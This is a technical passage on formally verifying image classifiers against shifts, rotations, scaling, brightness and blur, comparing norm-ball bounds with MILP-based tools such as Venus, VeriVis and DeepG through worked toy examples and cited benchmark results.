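For the image (0, 1, 0, 0), the maximum perturbation bound is 0.3 in the 1-norm. Shifting the image left by t pixels, with black entering from the right, gives (t, 1 − t, 0, 0). The white pixel loses t and its neighbour gains t, so the distance is 2t and the bound covers shifts below 0.15 pixel. The stroke score is 0.5 − t, which falls to 0.2 at t = 0.3. The prediction is still correct for shifts between 0.15 and 0.3 pixel, but the bound does not guarantee this.

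The table gives the same comparison for other transformations. For rotation and scaling, the interpolation is both horizontal and vertical, so each new pixel combines up to four old ones. Points outside the original image count as black, and pixel values above 1 are set to 1.

| transformation | range the bound of 0.3 covers | prediction changes at | 1-norm distance there |
|---|---|---|---|
| shift to the left | below 0.15 pixel | 0.3 pixel | 0.6 |
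| shift to the right | below 0.3 pixel | 0.3 pixel | 0.3 |
| rotation, either direction | below 11.9° | 19.0° | 0.46 |
| enlargement | factor below 1.18 | factor 1.58 | 0.67 |
| reduction | factor above 0.754 | factor 0.754 | 0.3 |
| lower contrast | c above 0.7 | c = 0.7 | 0.3 |
| higher brightness | β below 0.1 | never | – |

In three of the rows, the prediction changes exactly at the edge of the ball. A shift to the right pushes the white pixel out of the picture, and a reduction or a loss of contrast also only darkens it. All three pass through (0, 0.7, 0, 0), the image produced by the smallest perturbation that the solver found earlier, so no dedicated analysis could give a stronger guarantee for them than the bound does. The other transformations also change pixels that have no effect on the score or that raise it. These changes use up part of the allowance of 0.3 without bringing the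 prediction closer to changing. Brightening is the extreme case because it only raises the stroke score, yet it changes three pixels by β each and so uses up the whole allowance at β = 0.1.

The rotation figures look large because every pixel in a 2×2 image lies within 0.71 of a pixel from the centre. A rotation of 11.9 degrees moves a point ten pixels from the centre by about two pixels.

The result also depends on how the program fills the pixels that enter at the border. If it repeats the outermost column instead of adding black, a shift to the left gives (t, 1, 0, 0), and the prediction does not change for any shift up to a full pixel. A claim that a network is "robust to shifts of one pixel" is therefore incomplete without the fill rule, just as a perturbation bound is incomplete without its norm.

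With the ∞-norm, the bound for this image is also 0.3, but it covers leftward shifts of up to 0.3 pixels and brightness changes of up to 0.3, so a norm bound can be quite informative for small transformations of small images.

### Why a larger ball is no remedy

However a network is trained, at most one class can contain images with ∞-norm bounds above 0.5. Every image with pixel values between 0 and 1 lies within an ∞-norm distance of 0.5 from the uniform grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. If an image of a 3 and an image of an 8 both had bounds above 0.5, the grey image would lie within both bounds, and the network would have to classify it as both a 3 and an 8. A one-pixel shift of a black-to-white edge changes some pixels by 1, twice the 0.5 limit.

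A similar argument works in every norm. If two images a and b belong to different classes, their bounds satisfy

$$\Phi_a+\Phi_b\le\|a-b\|.$$

If a network puts two images in different classes, their bounds cannot add up to more than the distance between the images. Otherwise some image on the straight line between them would lie in both balls. In the four-pixel network, the completely black image belongs to the class "empty" and has a bound of 0.7, since two of the pixels must together reach 0.7 to produce a tie. The image (0, 1, 0, 0) has a bound of 0.3, and its distance from the black image is 1, exactly the sum of the two bounds. Moving the white pixel one place to the left gives an image at distance 2. If a network puts the black image and the image with one white pixel in different classes, the 1-norm bound for the white-pixel image is at most 1, which is too small to cover that move.

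Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, illustrate this with two altered versions of an MNIST digit, a brighter one at a distance of 17.16 from the original and one with random noise added at a distance of 16.02. A person would expect the network to classify the brighter digit like the original and would be less sure about the noisy one, yet any ball around the original that contains the brighter digit also contains the noisy one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio call these distances ∞-norms, which is possible only if the pixel values run beyond 1, for example from 0 to 255, where 17.16 would be about 7% of the range. The argument requires only that both distances use the same norm and scale.

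Enlarging a norm ball to cover shifted images leads to false alarms. A sideways shift has one parameter, so the shifted versions of an image form a curve. A ball around an MNIST image extends in 784 directions, one per pixel, and almost none of the images in it are shifted versions of the original. A solver that searches a ball large enough to contain the whole curve will probably find a misclassified image, but that image probably won't be a shifted one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio raise this objection to methods that enclose a set of transformed images in a simpler, larger region, because the violations these methods report may be irrelevant to the transformation.

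### Networks trained to resist pixel noise

The geometry does not settle whether networks that resist small perturbations well also tend to handle rotations well. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The tests combined rotations of up to 30 degrees either way with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. They covered all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts for every test image, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

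The experiments also included MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks whose training included ∞-norm adversarial examples. Such training aims to enlarge the ∞-norm bounds of typical images, although nobody computed these networks' bounds. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified images.

| data and training | unchanged | random transformation | worst of grid | worst shift alone | worst rotation alone |
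|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 26.02 | 89.80 | 70.98 |
| MNIST, ∞-norm | 98.65 | 88.02 | 1.20 | 34.13 | 72.03 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 2.80 | 66.17 | 24.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ∞-norm | 80.21 | 58.33 | 6.02 | 59.02 | 20.98 |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 | 60.42 | 44.98 |

On MNIST, the network trained against pixel noise was much less accurate than the ordinary one under the full grid of shifts and rotations, at 1.20% compared with 26.02%. Shifts caused most of this gap, since the two networks were almost equal under rotation alone. On CIFAR-10, the network trained against pixel noise did slightly better than the ordinary one under the full grid and slightly worse under shifts or rotations alone. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to pixel noise is largely independent of robustness to shifts and rotations. The MNIST result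 is worse than independence would suggest, but it comes from a single network, and the CIFAR-10 results don't show a similar drop.

The test is severe because it allows rotations of 30 degrees and shifts of 10% of the image, and counts the worst of 775 attempts. The random transformations in the table are closer to ordinary use, and under them the standard CIFAR-10 network still lost more than 30 percentage points of accuracy. Cropping did not cause the losses. When Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas, so that no part could leave the picture, accuracy against the grid was still 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

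In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested 18 larger ImageNet classifiers by searching for the worst combination of a rotation of up to 20 degrees, a shift of up to 22.4 pixels and a change of scale of up to 10%. The accuracy of the Inception v3 network fell from 73.6% to 28.2%. An adversarially trained version fell from 75.0% to 30.6%, so the adversarial training made little difference. The best of the 18, a large transformer called BEiT, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%.

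These experiments also show that testing a few angles cannot replace a proof. In the plots by Engstrom and colleagues, correct and incorrect angles alternate for the same image, so success at 5 and 10 degrees does not establish success at 7. Attacks that follow the gradient work well for pixel noise, but here they get stuck before reaching the worst transformation. On the standard MNIST network, the gradient attack left accuracy at 79.84%, while the grid search brought it down to 26.02%. Even the worst of ten random transformations lowered accuracy more than the gradient attack did. The grid's angles are two degrees apart, so the true worst-case accuracy can be lower still.

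Training on transformed images helps, but how much depends on the dataset. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data raised accuracy against the grid to 95.79% on MNIST and 58.90% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.90% on ImageNet. The most effective method of Engstrom and colleagues trained each network on the worst of ten random transformations of every image, then took a majority vote over several transformed copies at test time. Its accuracy was 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Developers can therefore make networks considerably more robust to rotation, but they have to train for it specifically.

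### Newer vision models

Larger models and training sets have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) studied the shift produced by turning a camera slightly, where one column of pixels leaves the picture and a column of previously unseen scene enters on the other side. They imitated this by cropping slightly different 224 × 224 pixel windows from a 256 × 256 photograph. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs whose predicted class stays the same under the worst shift of the given size.

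| model | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.45 | 78.16 | 69.78 |
| OpenCLIP | 85.37 | 74.55 | 65.25 |
| DINOv2 | 93.45 | 88.50 | 84.16 |
| AFC | 97.28 | 93.67 | 87.67 |

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were trained on very large collections of images, whereas AFC is a network designed to guarantee the same output after any cyclic shift, in which the column that leaves one side of the image re-enters on the other. This guarantee holds, but real cameras do not produce cyclic shifts, and a realistic one-pixel shift still changed AFC's predicted class for almost 3% of the photographs. The proof covers only cyclic shifts, much as a perturbation bound covers only the inputs inside its ball.

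Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible smaller window in the photograph, and the network receives only the highest-scoring window. After a small shift, the same window usually still scores highest, so the network receives the same input. With one version of this rule, the share of photographs that DINOv2 classified the same way after a one-pixel shift rose from 93.45% to 98.68%, while its accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.66%.

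Later studies tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images cyclically by up to 16 pixels and rotated them by 30 degrees in each direction. In one case, a model was asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and a two-pixel shift changed its answer from "yes" to "no". Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran similar tests on a newer model. The table gives the percentage of images for which at least one shift or rotation changed the answer and, in brackets, the percentage of individual attempts that changed it.

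| model | source | shifts | rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 19 (8) | 15 (8) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 17 (7) | 16 (8) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 17 (6) | 17 (8) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Wani and colleagues | 16.8 (6.2) | 16.6 (12.2) |

The first two models are no longer current, and their figures come from only 560 images. Some of the changed answers are also legitimate, because the answer to a question such as whether a squirrel is climbing up depends on the picture's orientation. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated such questions from the rest and found that they were more sensitive to rotation, but many of the other answers changed too.

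In the tests by Wani and colleagues, shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones. These changes would mostly cancel out in average accuracy, but a robustness bound concerns whether an answer changes, even from wrong to correct.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers with more parameters tended to withstand transformations better. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) likewise reports higher accuracy on rotated images for larger versions of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, with 57.4% for a large version and 30.1% for a small one. Wani and colleagues, however, found that larger vision-language models were more accurate but no more stable. The studies may disagree partly because they use different measures. A model that is more accurate on all images will usually also be more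 accurate on rotated ones, even if rotation changes its answers just as often.

Two studies measured how edits to an image change its embedding, the list of numbers that a vision model computes from the image and passes on to other programs. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the similarity between the embeddings of an image and its rotated copy falls as the angle grows, for all four models tested and most steeply for DINOv2. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues applied nine common edits, including changes of brightness and contrast, and found that CLIP and DINOv2 models were generally not robust. These results are weaker evidence about classification, because an embedding can change without changing the predicted class. However, Liu and colleagues also found that the loss of accuracy grows roughly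 linearly with the size of the change in the embedding.

None of these large models has a known maximum perturbation bound, because they are far too big for exact solvers. The measurements show that newer systems are still sensitive to small shifts and rotations. The comparison of adversarially trained and ordinary networks remains the best evidence for the narrower claim that resisting pixel noise does not make a network resist rotation.

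### Is the norm ball the wrong requirement?

Some researchers conclude that verification should move away from norm balls. Engstrom and colleagues observe that the field adopted norms as a substitute for visual similarity because nobody has precisely defined what looks alike to people. Images that are close enough in norm do look alike, but a slightly rotated image also looks the same and can be far from the original in norm. Kouvaros and Lomuscio hold that a perception system is robust if it gives the same label to every pair of images that people cannot tell apart. A self-driving car should recognise an object whatever the camera angle, the light or the object's position in the picture, and small pixel changes are only a fraction of that variation.

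This criticism is persuasive when a norm bound is used as a general certificate of robustness, but less so when it is used for the sensor contract that Cheng and colleagues had in mind. That contract does not depend on whether two readings look alike to a person, and many of the inputs they considered are not images. A proof about rotations cannot replace one about noise, because sensors add noise to upright and tilted images alike, and a network that handles every rotation is still unsafe if slight noise changes its answer.

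Unlike a guarantee for transformations, a norm bound applies regardless of what caused the change. It covers dust on the lens, a faulty pixel and a compression error, even if no engineer thought of them, as long as the total change stays below Φ. A proof for rotations between −5 and 5 degrees covers only the images that those rotations produce, so it no longer applies if one pixel of a rotated image differs by 0.001.

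Choosing the range of a transformation takes judgement, just as choosing the radius of a ball does. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so no one should require a classifier to give the same answer at every angle. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore limit their definition to a stated range of parameters, and note that it would make little sense to include a photometric change that turns every pixel black.

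A camera in use is usually both slightly misaligned and noisy. Engstrom and colleagues found that combining rotations and shifts with ∞-norm noise lowers accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate losses, and they regard the combination as the next step towards a suitable notion of similarity. Counting the misalignment as part of the noise wastes much of the allowance. In the four-pixel example, a shift of 0.1 pixel to the left changes the image by 0.2, which leaves only 0.1 of the original 0.3 for noise. Recomputing the bound for the shifted image (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) gives 0.2, twice as much. For a shift of 0.2 pixel, the first method leaves nothing, while the recomputed bound is still 0.1. But a recomputed bound holds for only one position, and a loosely mounted camera can settle anywhere in its range. To guarantee the larger allowance for all positions, a verifier has to represent the shift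 itself in its constraints.

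## Venus: putting translation, scaling and brightness inside the mixed-integer program

Kouvaros and Lomuscio represent the shift, scale factor or brightness change as a variable in the mixed-integer program. Constraints define the network's input as the image transformed by that variable, so the solver searches over these transformations instead of arbitrary perturbations. Their tool, Venus, builds such a program for one image at a time and passes it to Gurobi.

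Write T_d(x) for the image x after a transformation with parameters d, for instance a shift by d = (2, −1) pixels, and D for the set of parameters to check. A network N is locally transformationally robust for x, T and D if

$$N(T_d(x))=N(x)\quad\text{for every } d\in D.$$

The word "local" means that the property concerns a single image. No norm appears in it.

### Transformations as extra layers

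Venus treats a transformation as an extra layer between the fixed image and the network. For contrast and brightness, this layer computes cxⱼ + β for every pixel j, with c and β confined to chosen ranges. Because the image is fixed, xⱼ is a constant, so the new pixel value is linear in c and β and the layer needs no binary variables.

For translation and scaling, Venus lists the allowed instances and gives each one a binary variable δ. The δ must add up to 1, so the solver picks exactly one instance. A translated pixel is then

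$$x'_{u,v}=\sum_{(a,b)\in D}\delta_{a,b}\;x_{u+a,\,v+b}.$$

For example, the four-pixel image (0, 1, 0, 0) might be allowed either to stay in place or to move one pixel to the left. If the variables δ₀ and δ₁ represent these two options, the transformed image is (δ₁, δ₀, 0, 0). Shifts of −1 to 1 pixel in both directions give nine instances, and shifts of −9 to 9 pixels give 361.

Venus scales images by whole-number factors. It shrinks an image by a factor of d by replacing each d × d block of pixels with its average, and enlarges an image by copying each pixel into a d × d block. The formulas keep the top left corner in place. If the image stays at 28 × 28 pixels, doubling shows only the top left quarter of the original, and halving fits the whole digit into the top left quarter of the frame. The camera of a self-driving car approaching a sign would record a much more gradual change in size.

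The rest of the program is the familiar big-M encoding, except that max-pooling needs fewer binary variables. Earlier encodings used one for each value in a group. Kouvaros and Lomuscio number the values in binary, so two variables can select the largest of four. They select the rival class the same way, using four variables for ten classes.

Several transformations can be applied in sequence as successive layers, but this requires an encoding step that the published constraints omit. If a contrast change follows a translation, c multiplies a pixel value that depends on the binary variables δ, which produces products of variables. The program can remain a MILP because big-M constraints give an exact linear encoding of the product of a binary variable and a bounded continuous one.

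### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

A real camera rarely moves by a whole number of pixels, so modelling its movement requires interpolation. Kouvaros and Lomuscio report that they also encoded interpolation as a MILP, but that it needed too many binary variables for the solver to handle. They instead added a layer after the transformations that lets each pixel change independently by up to ρ. This layer needs only two inequalities per pixel and gives an ∞-norm ball around each listed image. If ρ is large enough, the balls contain every image that interpolation could produce.

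They set this sufficient radius to the variance of the image. If they mean the statistical variance, the radius is too small. For example, the image (0, 1, 0, 0) has variance 0.1875, but shifting it half a pixel to the left gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which differs by 0.5 from both neighbouring whole-pixel shifts. A radius equal to the difference between the brightest and darkest values is always enough, because interpolated values stay between them. But if the image contains both black and white, this radius is 1 and the ball contains every possible image.

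Even the radius of 0.5 causes false alarms. If the program repeats the outermost column at the border, no leftward shift of up to a pixel changes the four-pixel network's prediction for (0, 1, 0, 0). With ρ = 0.5, the solver would still report (0, 0.5, 0, 0) as a counterexample, although no leftward shift produces it.

The completeness theorem, which states that the network is locally transformationally robust exactly when the program has no solution, does not extend to this substitute. Its proof concerns a program with the transformation layer and the network but without the ∞-norm layer, so the theorem covers every contrast and brightness in a continuous range, and every listed shift and scale factor. With the ∞-norm layer, the absence of a solution still proves robustness to interpolated shifts if ρ is large enough, but a solution may be an image unrelated to any shift. Kouvaros and Lomuscio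 had objected to earlier methods because they allowed such irrelevant violations.

### The experiment on MNIST

The test network had 1,481 nodes, with one convolutional layer and an output layer, and was 93% accurate on MNIST. Kouvaros and Lomuscio chose 100 images that it classified correctly and gave Gurobi 200 seconds for each. They call an image "verified" if the solver reached an answer in time, even if the answer was that the network is not robust. The table shows a selection of their results, with "decided" in place of "verified".

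| transformation | range | images decided | of these, robust | average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| translation | −1 to 1 pixel | 5 | 0 | 48 |
| translation | −3 to 3 pixels | 63 | 0 | 15 |
| translation | −9 to 9 pixels | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| reduction | factors 2 and 3 | 97 | 0 | 2 |
| reduction | factors 2 to 9 | 96 | 7 | 3 |
| enlargement | factors 2 to 7 | 97 | 2 | 4 |
| enlargement | factors 2 to 9 | 96 | 7 | 3 |
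| brightness and contrast | β 0.01 to 0.03, c 0.99 to 1.01 | 100 | 2 | 1.1 |
| brightness and contrast | β 0.1 to 0.7, c 0.5 to 1.5 | 97 | 0 | 5.5 |

In almost every case that Venus decided, the network was not robust. Venus found no image robust to translation, even by one pixel, though it left 95 of the 100 images undecided at that range. Kouvaros and Lomuscio suggest that Gurobi could apply some of its optimisations only to the wider ranges. A simpler explanation is that a wider range contains more counterexamples, and the solver can stop at the first one.

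The 95 undecided images are also odd because Gurobi should not need 200 seconds for a program that only chooses among nine images. The ∞-norm layer was probably switched on, so Gurobi spent most of its time searching the nine balls around those images. Kouvaros and Lomuscio do not report the ρ they used, so it is unclear how many failures came from the transformation and how many from the extra noise. The same doubt applies to brightness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smaller brightness range changes no pixel by more than 0.04, yet 98 of 100 images failed.

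Some of the robust counts also contradict one another. An image that withstands reductions by all factors from 2 to 9 must also withstand factors 2 and 3. The solver found 97 images not robust for factors 2 and 3, so at most three can be robust for the wider range, but the table lists seven. For enlargement, the results for factors 2 to 7 allow at most five robust images, but the table again lists seven for the wider range. Either the table contains errors, or the images or the radius differed between rows. The finding that few images pass does not depend on these entries, but the individual counts are hard to trust.

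Kouvaros and Lomuscio also used the counterexamples for training. A network trained on the 60,000 MNIST images classified 19% of transformed images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. They generated more than 10,000 transformed images with Venus, added them to the training set and trained the network again, which raised its accuracy on transformed images to 26%. They did not compare this with adding the same number of randomly transformed images, so the result does not show that images found by a solver are better for training than random ones.

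### Small lists and straight lines need no solver

For one fixed image, running the network nine times is enough to check nine whole-pixel translations. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced VeriVis, a verifier that checks images one by one in this way. This is possible because pixel positions and 8-bit pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous range of parameters often produces only finitely many different images. A brightness change has at most 511 distinct settings, from −255 to 255, and a contrast change has at most 256 × 256 = 65,536.

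Rotation also produces a finite number of distinct images if the program moves each pixel to the nearest grid position instead of interpolating. VeriVis computes the angles at which some pixel moves to a new position and tests those. A 299 × 299 pixel image rotated by up to 2 degrees either way has at most 95,496 such angles.

VeriVis treats the network as a black box, so Pei and colleagues could apply it to commercial image-recognition services and large ImageNet classifiers. Across 15 systems and 12 kinds of transformation, it proved an average of 31.7% of the tested images safe and found violations for the others. If the list of transformed images is complete, running the network on all of them is as conclusive as Kouvaros and Lomuscio's theorem, and it also accounts for rounding errors in the network as it actually runs. Kouvaros and Lomuscio nevertheless describe this approach as a heuristic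 search that cannot guarantee to find every violation.

Listing every setting becomes unwieldy when transformations combine. Contrast and brightness together allow up to 33 million settings, and independent noise in every pixel allows too many to list.

A transformation with one continuous parameter does not require a MILP either if the transformed images lie on a straight line. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, follow such a line through the network layer by layer and mark every point where a ReLU switches. The scores are linear between neighbouring marks, so the scores at the marks and the line's endpoints determine all the others. For the leftward shift of the four-pixel image with black entering at the border, (t, 1 − t, 0, 0), both neurons switch at t = 0.5. The stroke score is 0.5 at t = 0, 0 at t = 0.5 and −1 at t = 1. Between t = 0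 and t = 0.5 it falls linearly, reaching 0.2 at t = 0.3, where the prediction changes.

In the worst case, the number of marks grows exponentially with the number of layers, but in practice the algorithm often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 neurons. In a network that advises pilots how to avoid collisions, Sotoudeh and Thakur found a stretch of "strong left" advice in the middle of a "weak left" range of distances, which a test at sampled distances had missed.

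In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) tested a wildfire detector for aircraft. They added a fire signal to real infrared background images and asked whether making the signal up to twice as strong could ever lower the network's confidence. The images b + s·t, with background b, signal pattern t and varying strength s, again form a straight line. α,β-CROWN resolved all 2,011 cases within five minutes each. It proved the property for 1,134 images and found counterexamples for the other 877, so in 44% of cases a stronger fire signal could lower the network's confidence.

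### Which transformations a MILP represents exactly

A MILP solver is worth using when the transformation has several continuous parameters or is combined with noise. Tjeng and colleagues state that, for the program to be exact, the set of allowed inputs (here, the transformed images) must be a union of polyhedra, which are regions bounded by flat faces. A single point and a straight segment both qualify. The table applies this condition to transformations of one fixed image.

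| transformation | how pixel values depend on the parameters | exact in a MILP |
|---|---|---|
| contrast and brightness | linear | yes |
| whole-pixel shifts, listed scale factors | choice from a list | yes |
| shift in one direction with linear interpolation | linear between whole-pixel positions | yes |
| blur of variable strength towards a fixed pattern | linear | yes |
| shift in both directions with interpolation | product of the two shifts | no |
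| scaling by a variable factor in both directions | square of the inverse factor | no |
| rotation by a variable angle | sines, cosines and their products | no |

The third row follows from the formula for a shift by a fraction of a pixel, (1 − t)x + tSx, which describes a line segment from x to Sx. Shifts of more than one pixel form a chain of such segments, so the program needs a binary variable to select the segment.

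Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, prove a more general version. Blurring and sharpening replace each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours. If the weights depend linearly on a strength z, so do the new pixel values, because the old ones are constants. A one-directional shift is the special case with weights 1 − t and t.

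They tested this on ResNet18, which has 11.7 million parameters, using a later version of Venus. According to Imperial College London's *Venus* page, the toolkit now combines MILP with faster bounding methods and can split the input range into smaller pieces, which works well when the only input is z. Of 50 CIFAR-10 photographs, it proved 32 robust to a 3 × 3 pixel blur at any strength up to full, and found counterexamples for the other 18. With a 9 × 9 pixel blur, it proved 10 robust and found counterexamples for 40, and no run timed out with either blur.

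Brückner and Lomuscio also ran an older method that lets each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values in its neighbourhood. It proved none of the 50 photographs robust, even with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods. A proof by this method would be broader, since it would cover every blur pattern of that size, but the comparison shows how much harder robustness is to prove when a verifier replaces a line of images with a box.

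The products in the last three rows of the table bend the set of images. If the white pixel of (0, 1, 0, 0) moves left by s and down by t, both at most half a pixel, the stroke score is

$$0.5-s-t+2st.$$

When s = t, the prediction changes at a shift of 0.184 pixel in each direction. A linear program cannot contain the term 2st. The term is never negative, so dropping it is safe, but the program then proves robustness only for shifts below 0.15 pixel.

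Another approach is to replace the awkward function with a small neural network, which a verifier can handle. Refaeli and colleagues did this for the blur of a distant fire. The manufacturer supplied a nonlinear function that gives the fire's image on the sensor from its position within a pixel, its brightness and the blur of the individual lens. They trained a small ReLU network to approximate this function and placed it in front of the detector. Of 2,011 queries, α,β-CROWN proved 548, found counterexamples for 212 and left 1,251 undecided after four hours each on a graphics processor. The proofs assume that the approximation is accurate. Its error stayed below the sensor noise on test data, but nobody has yet proved this for all parameters, and the team lists it as future work.

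### Finding the largest tolerated shift

Kouvaros and Lomuscio ask a yes-or-no question about a chosen range. An engineer may prefer the largest range that is safe, and the program for the minimum adversarial distortion needs only a new objective to find it. For a one-directional shift, the solver can

$$\text{minimise } t\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_i(x(t))\ge s_m(x(t))\ \text{ for at least one } i\ne m.$$

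The optimum is the smallest shift that can change the prediction, and all smaller shifts are safe. For the leftward shift of the four-pixel image, this smallest shift is again 0.3 pixel, twice the range the norm bound covered.

With two parameters, the engineer must decide how to weigh one against the other. One option is to minimise a number r with |c − 1| ≤ r and |β| ≤ r. For (0, 1, 0, 0), the program without limits on pixel values returns r = 0.1, with c = 0.9 and β = −0.1. This gives three pixels the value −0.1, which no camera can produce. If the program sets negative values to 0, as an image format would, the answer rises to r = 0.15. Such limits are piecewise linear, so the MILP stays exact, but they add a binary variable for each pixel that can reach the end of its range. The constraints of Kouvaros and Lomuscio do not include them. The omission is harmless in this example because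 it makes the bound too small, but in general a proof about unlimited pixel values does not cover the clipped images that the network receives.

The same approach solves the problem of the loosely mounted camera. The solver minimises the size of the noise ε over all positions at once:

$$\text{minimise } \|\varepsilon\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le t\le 0.2\ \text{ and } x(t)+\varepsilon \text{ changes the class}.$$

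For the four-pixel image, the optimum is 0.1, reached at t = 0.2. Wherever the camera settles within this range, the prediction stays the same if the total noise is below 0.1. The noise must be added after the transformation, as sensor noise is. If it were added before a contrast change, the program would contain the product of c and ε and would no longer be linear.

*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* introduces VeriDou, a verifier that combines blur-like distortions with independent pixel noise in this way. Earlier methods check the two separately. In tests on 14,340 instances, VeriDou found substantially more adversarial examples in networks that those methods had rated as highly robust.

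## Rotation with interpolation: bounding every pixel over a range of angles

Rotation by a variable angle has no exact encoding as a MILP, so verifiers enclose the rotated images in a larger set that linear constraints can describe. They then check whether the network gives every image in that set the same class. If it does, the network is robust to every rotation in the range. If not, the misclassified image may be one that no rotation produces. This happens less often when the set fits the rotated images more closely.

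### How a rotated pixel gets its value

A program that rotates an image works backwards. For each pixel position in the new image, it applies the reverse rotation to find the corresponding point in the original. The most common interpolation rule, bilinear interpolation, gives this point (u, v) the value

$$I(u,v)=\sum_{k,l}p_{k,l}\,\max(0,\,1-|u-k|)\,\max(0,\,1-|v-l|),$$

where p with the indices k and l is the value of the original pixel centred at (k, l). Only pixels less than one unit away in both directions contribute, so at most four terms are nonzero. If contrast and brightness also vary, the program multiplies the result by the contrast factor and adds the brightness β.

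In the four-pixel image (0, 1, 0, 0), the white pixel has its centre at (0.5, 0.5). When the image turns 10° anticlockwise, the new top right pixel takes its value from the point (0.579, 0.406). This point is 0.079 to the right of the white pixel's centre and 0.094 below it, and all its other neighbours are black, so the value is (1 − 0.079)(1 − 0.094) = 0.834. At 20° the point is (0.641, 0.299) and the value is (1 − 0.141)(1 − 0.201) = 0.686. The stroke score is then 0.186, below the 0.2 of "empty", so the prediction has changed. For any anticlockwise angle θ up to 90°, the value is

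$$x_2(\theta)=\tfrac14\,(3-\cos\theta-\sin\theta)(1+\cos\theta-\sin\theta).$$

This function is not linear, since it falls by 0.166 over the first 10° and by 0.148 over the next 10°. It also has a kink at 0°, because a turn in either direction darkens the pixel. In larger images, kinks can appear wherever the sampled point in the original image crosses a line joining neighbouring pixel centres.

The interpolation rule affects the result as much as the angle does. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) gave what they believed was the first proof of robustness to rotation with interpolation. Their rule weights each neighbouring pixel by one minus its straight-line distance from the point, then divides by the sum of the weights, which differs from bilinear interpolation. With this rule, the four-pixel network keeps its prediction up to 28.7°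 instead of 19.0°.

### Boxes and lines

The simplest enclosure gives each pixel a lower and an upper bound on its value over the range of angles. Singh and colleagues compute these bounds by running the rotation program in interval arithmetic. The result is a box, like an ∞-norm ball but with a different width for each pixel. The box does not capture the constraint that all pixels rotate by the same angle, so it also contains images in which each pixel has rotated by a different angle.

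For example, suppose the image (1, 0, 0, 0), which the network classifies as "empty", can be rotated by up to 45° in either direction. A clockwise rotation brightens the top right pixel x₂, and an anticlockwise rotation brightens the bottom left pixel x₃. The brightened pixel reaches at most 0.396 while the other stays black. The neuron h₁ activates only if x₂ + x₃ exceeds 0.5, so it remains inactive and the prediction never changes. But the box also contains the image (0.396, 0.396, 0.396, 0), in which both pixels are bright. Its stroke score is 0.293, so the verifier reports a counterexample that no rotation produces.

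Linear bounds avoid this false alarm because they keep the angle as a variable. If φ is the clockwise angle in degrees, from −45 to 45, then

$$x_2\le 0.198+0.0044\,\varphi,\qquad x_3\le 0.198-0.0044\,\varphi.$$

The verifier adds these inequalities to cancel φ and gets an upper bound of 0.396 on x₂ + x₃ at every angle, which proves that h₁ is inactive over the whole range.

Splitting the range at 0° would also have made the proof work with intervals, because one of the two pixels stays black in each half. Singh and colleagues use such splitting, dividing the range of angles into parts and verifying each one separately. To analyse the network fewer times, they subdivide each part, compute a box for each piece, and analyse the network on the smallest box that contains them all. They can also add pixel noise to the image before rotating it, which makes it impractical to list all the possible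 images.

### From sampled angles to a safe line

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced the linear bounds with a system called DeepG, which finds a lower and an upper line for every pixel.

1. DeepG samples angles from the range and computes the pixel's value at each.
2. A linear program finds the line with the smallest average distance below the sampled values, subject to never rising above any of them.
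3. The line may still be too high between the samples, so DeepG computes a limit on the largest violation and lowers the line by that amount.

Balunović and colleagues demonstrate this on one pixel of a handwritten digit. The pixel's values at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The linear program returns the line 1.07 − 0.90φ. This cannot be a valid lower bound, because it gives 1.07 at φ = 0 and no pixel value exceeds 1. The third step finds a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90φ.

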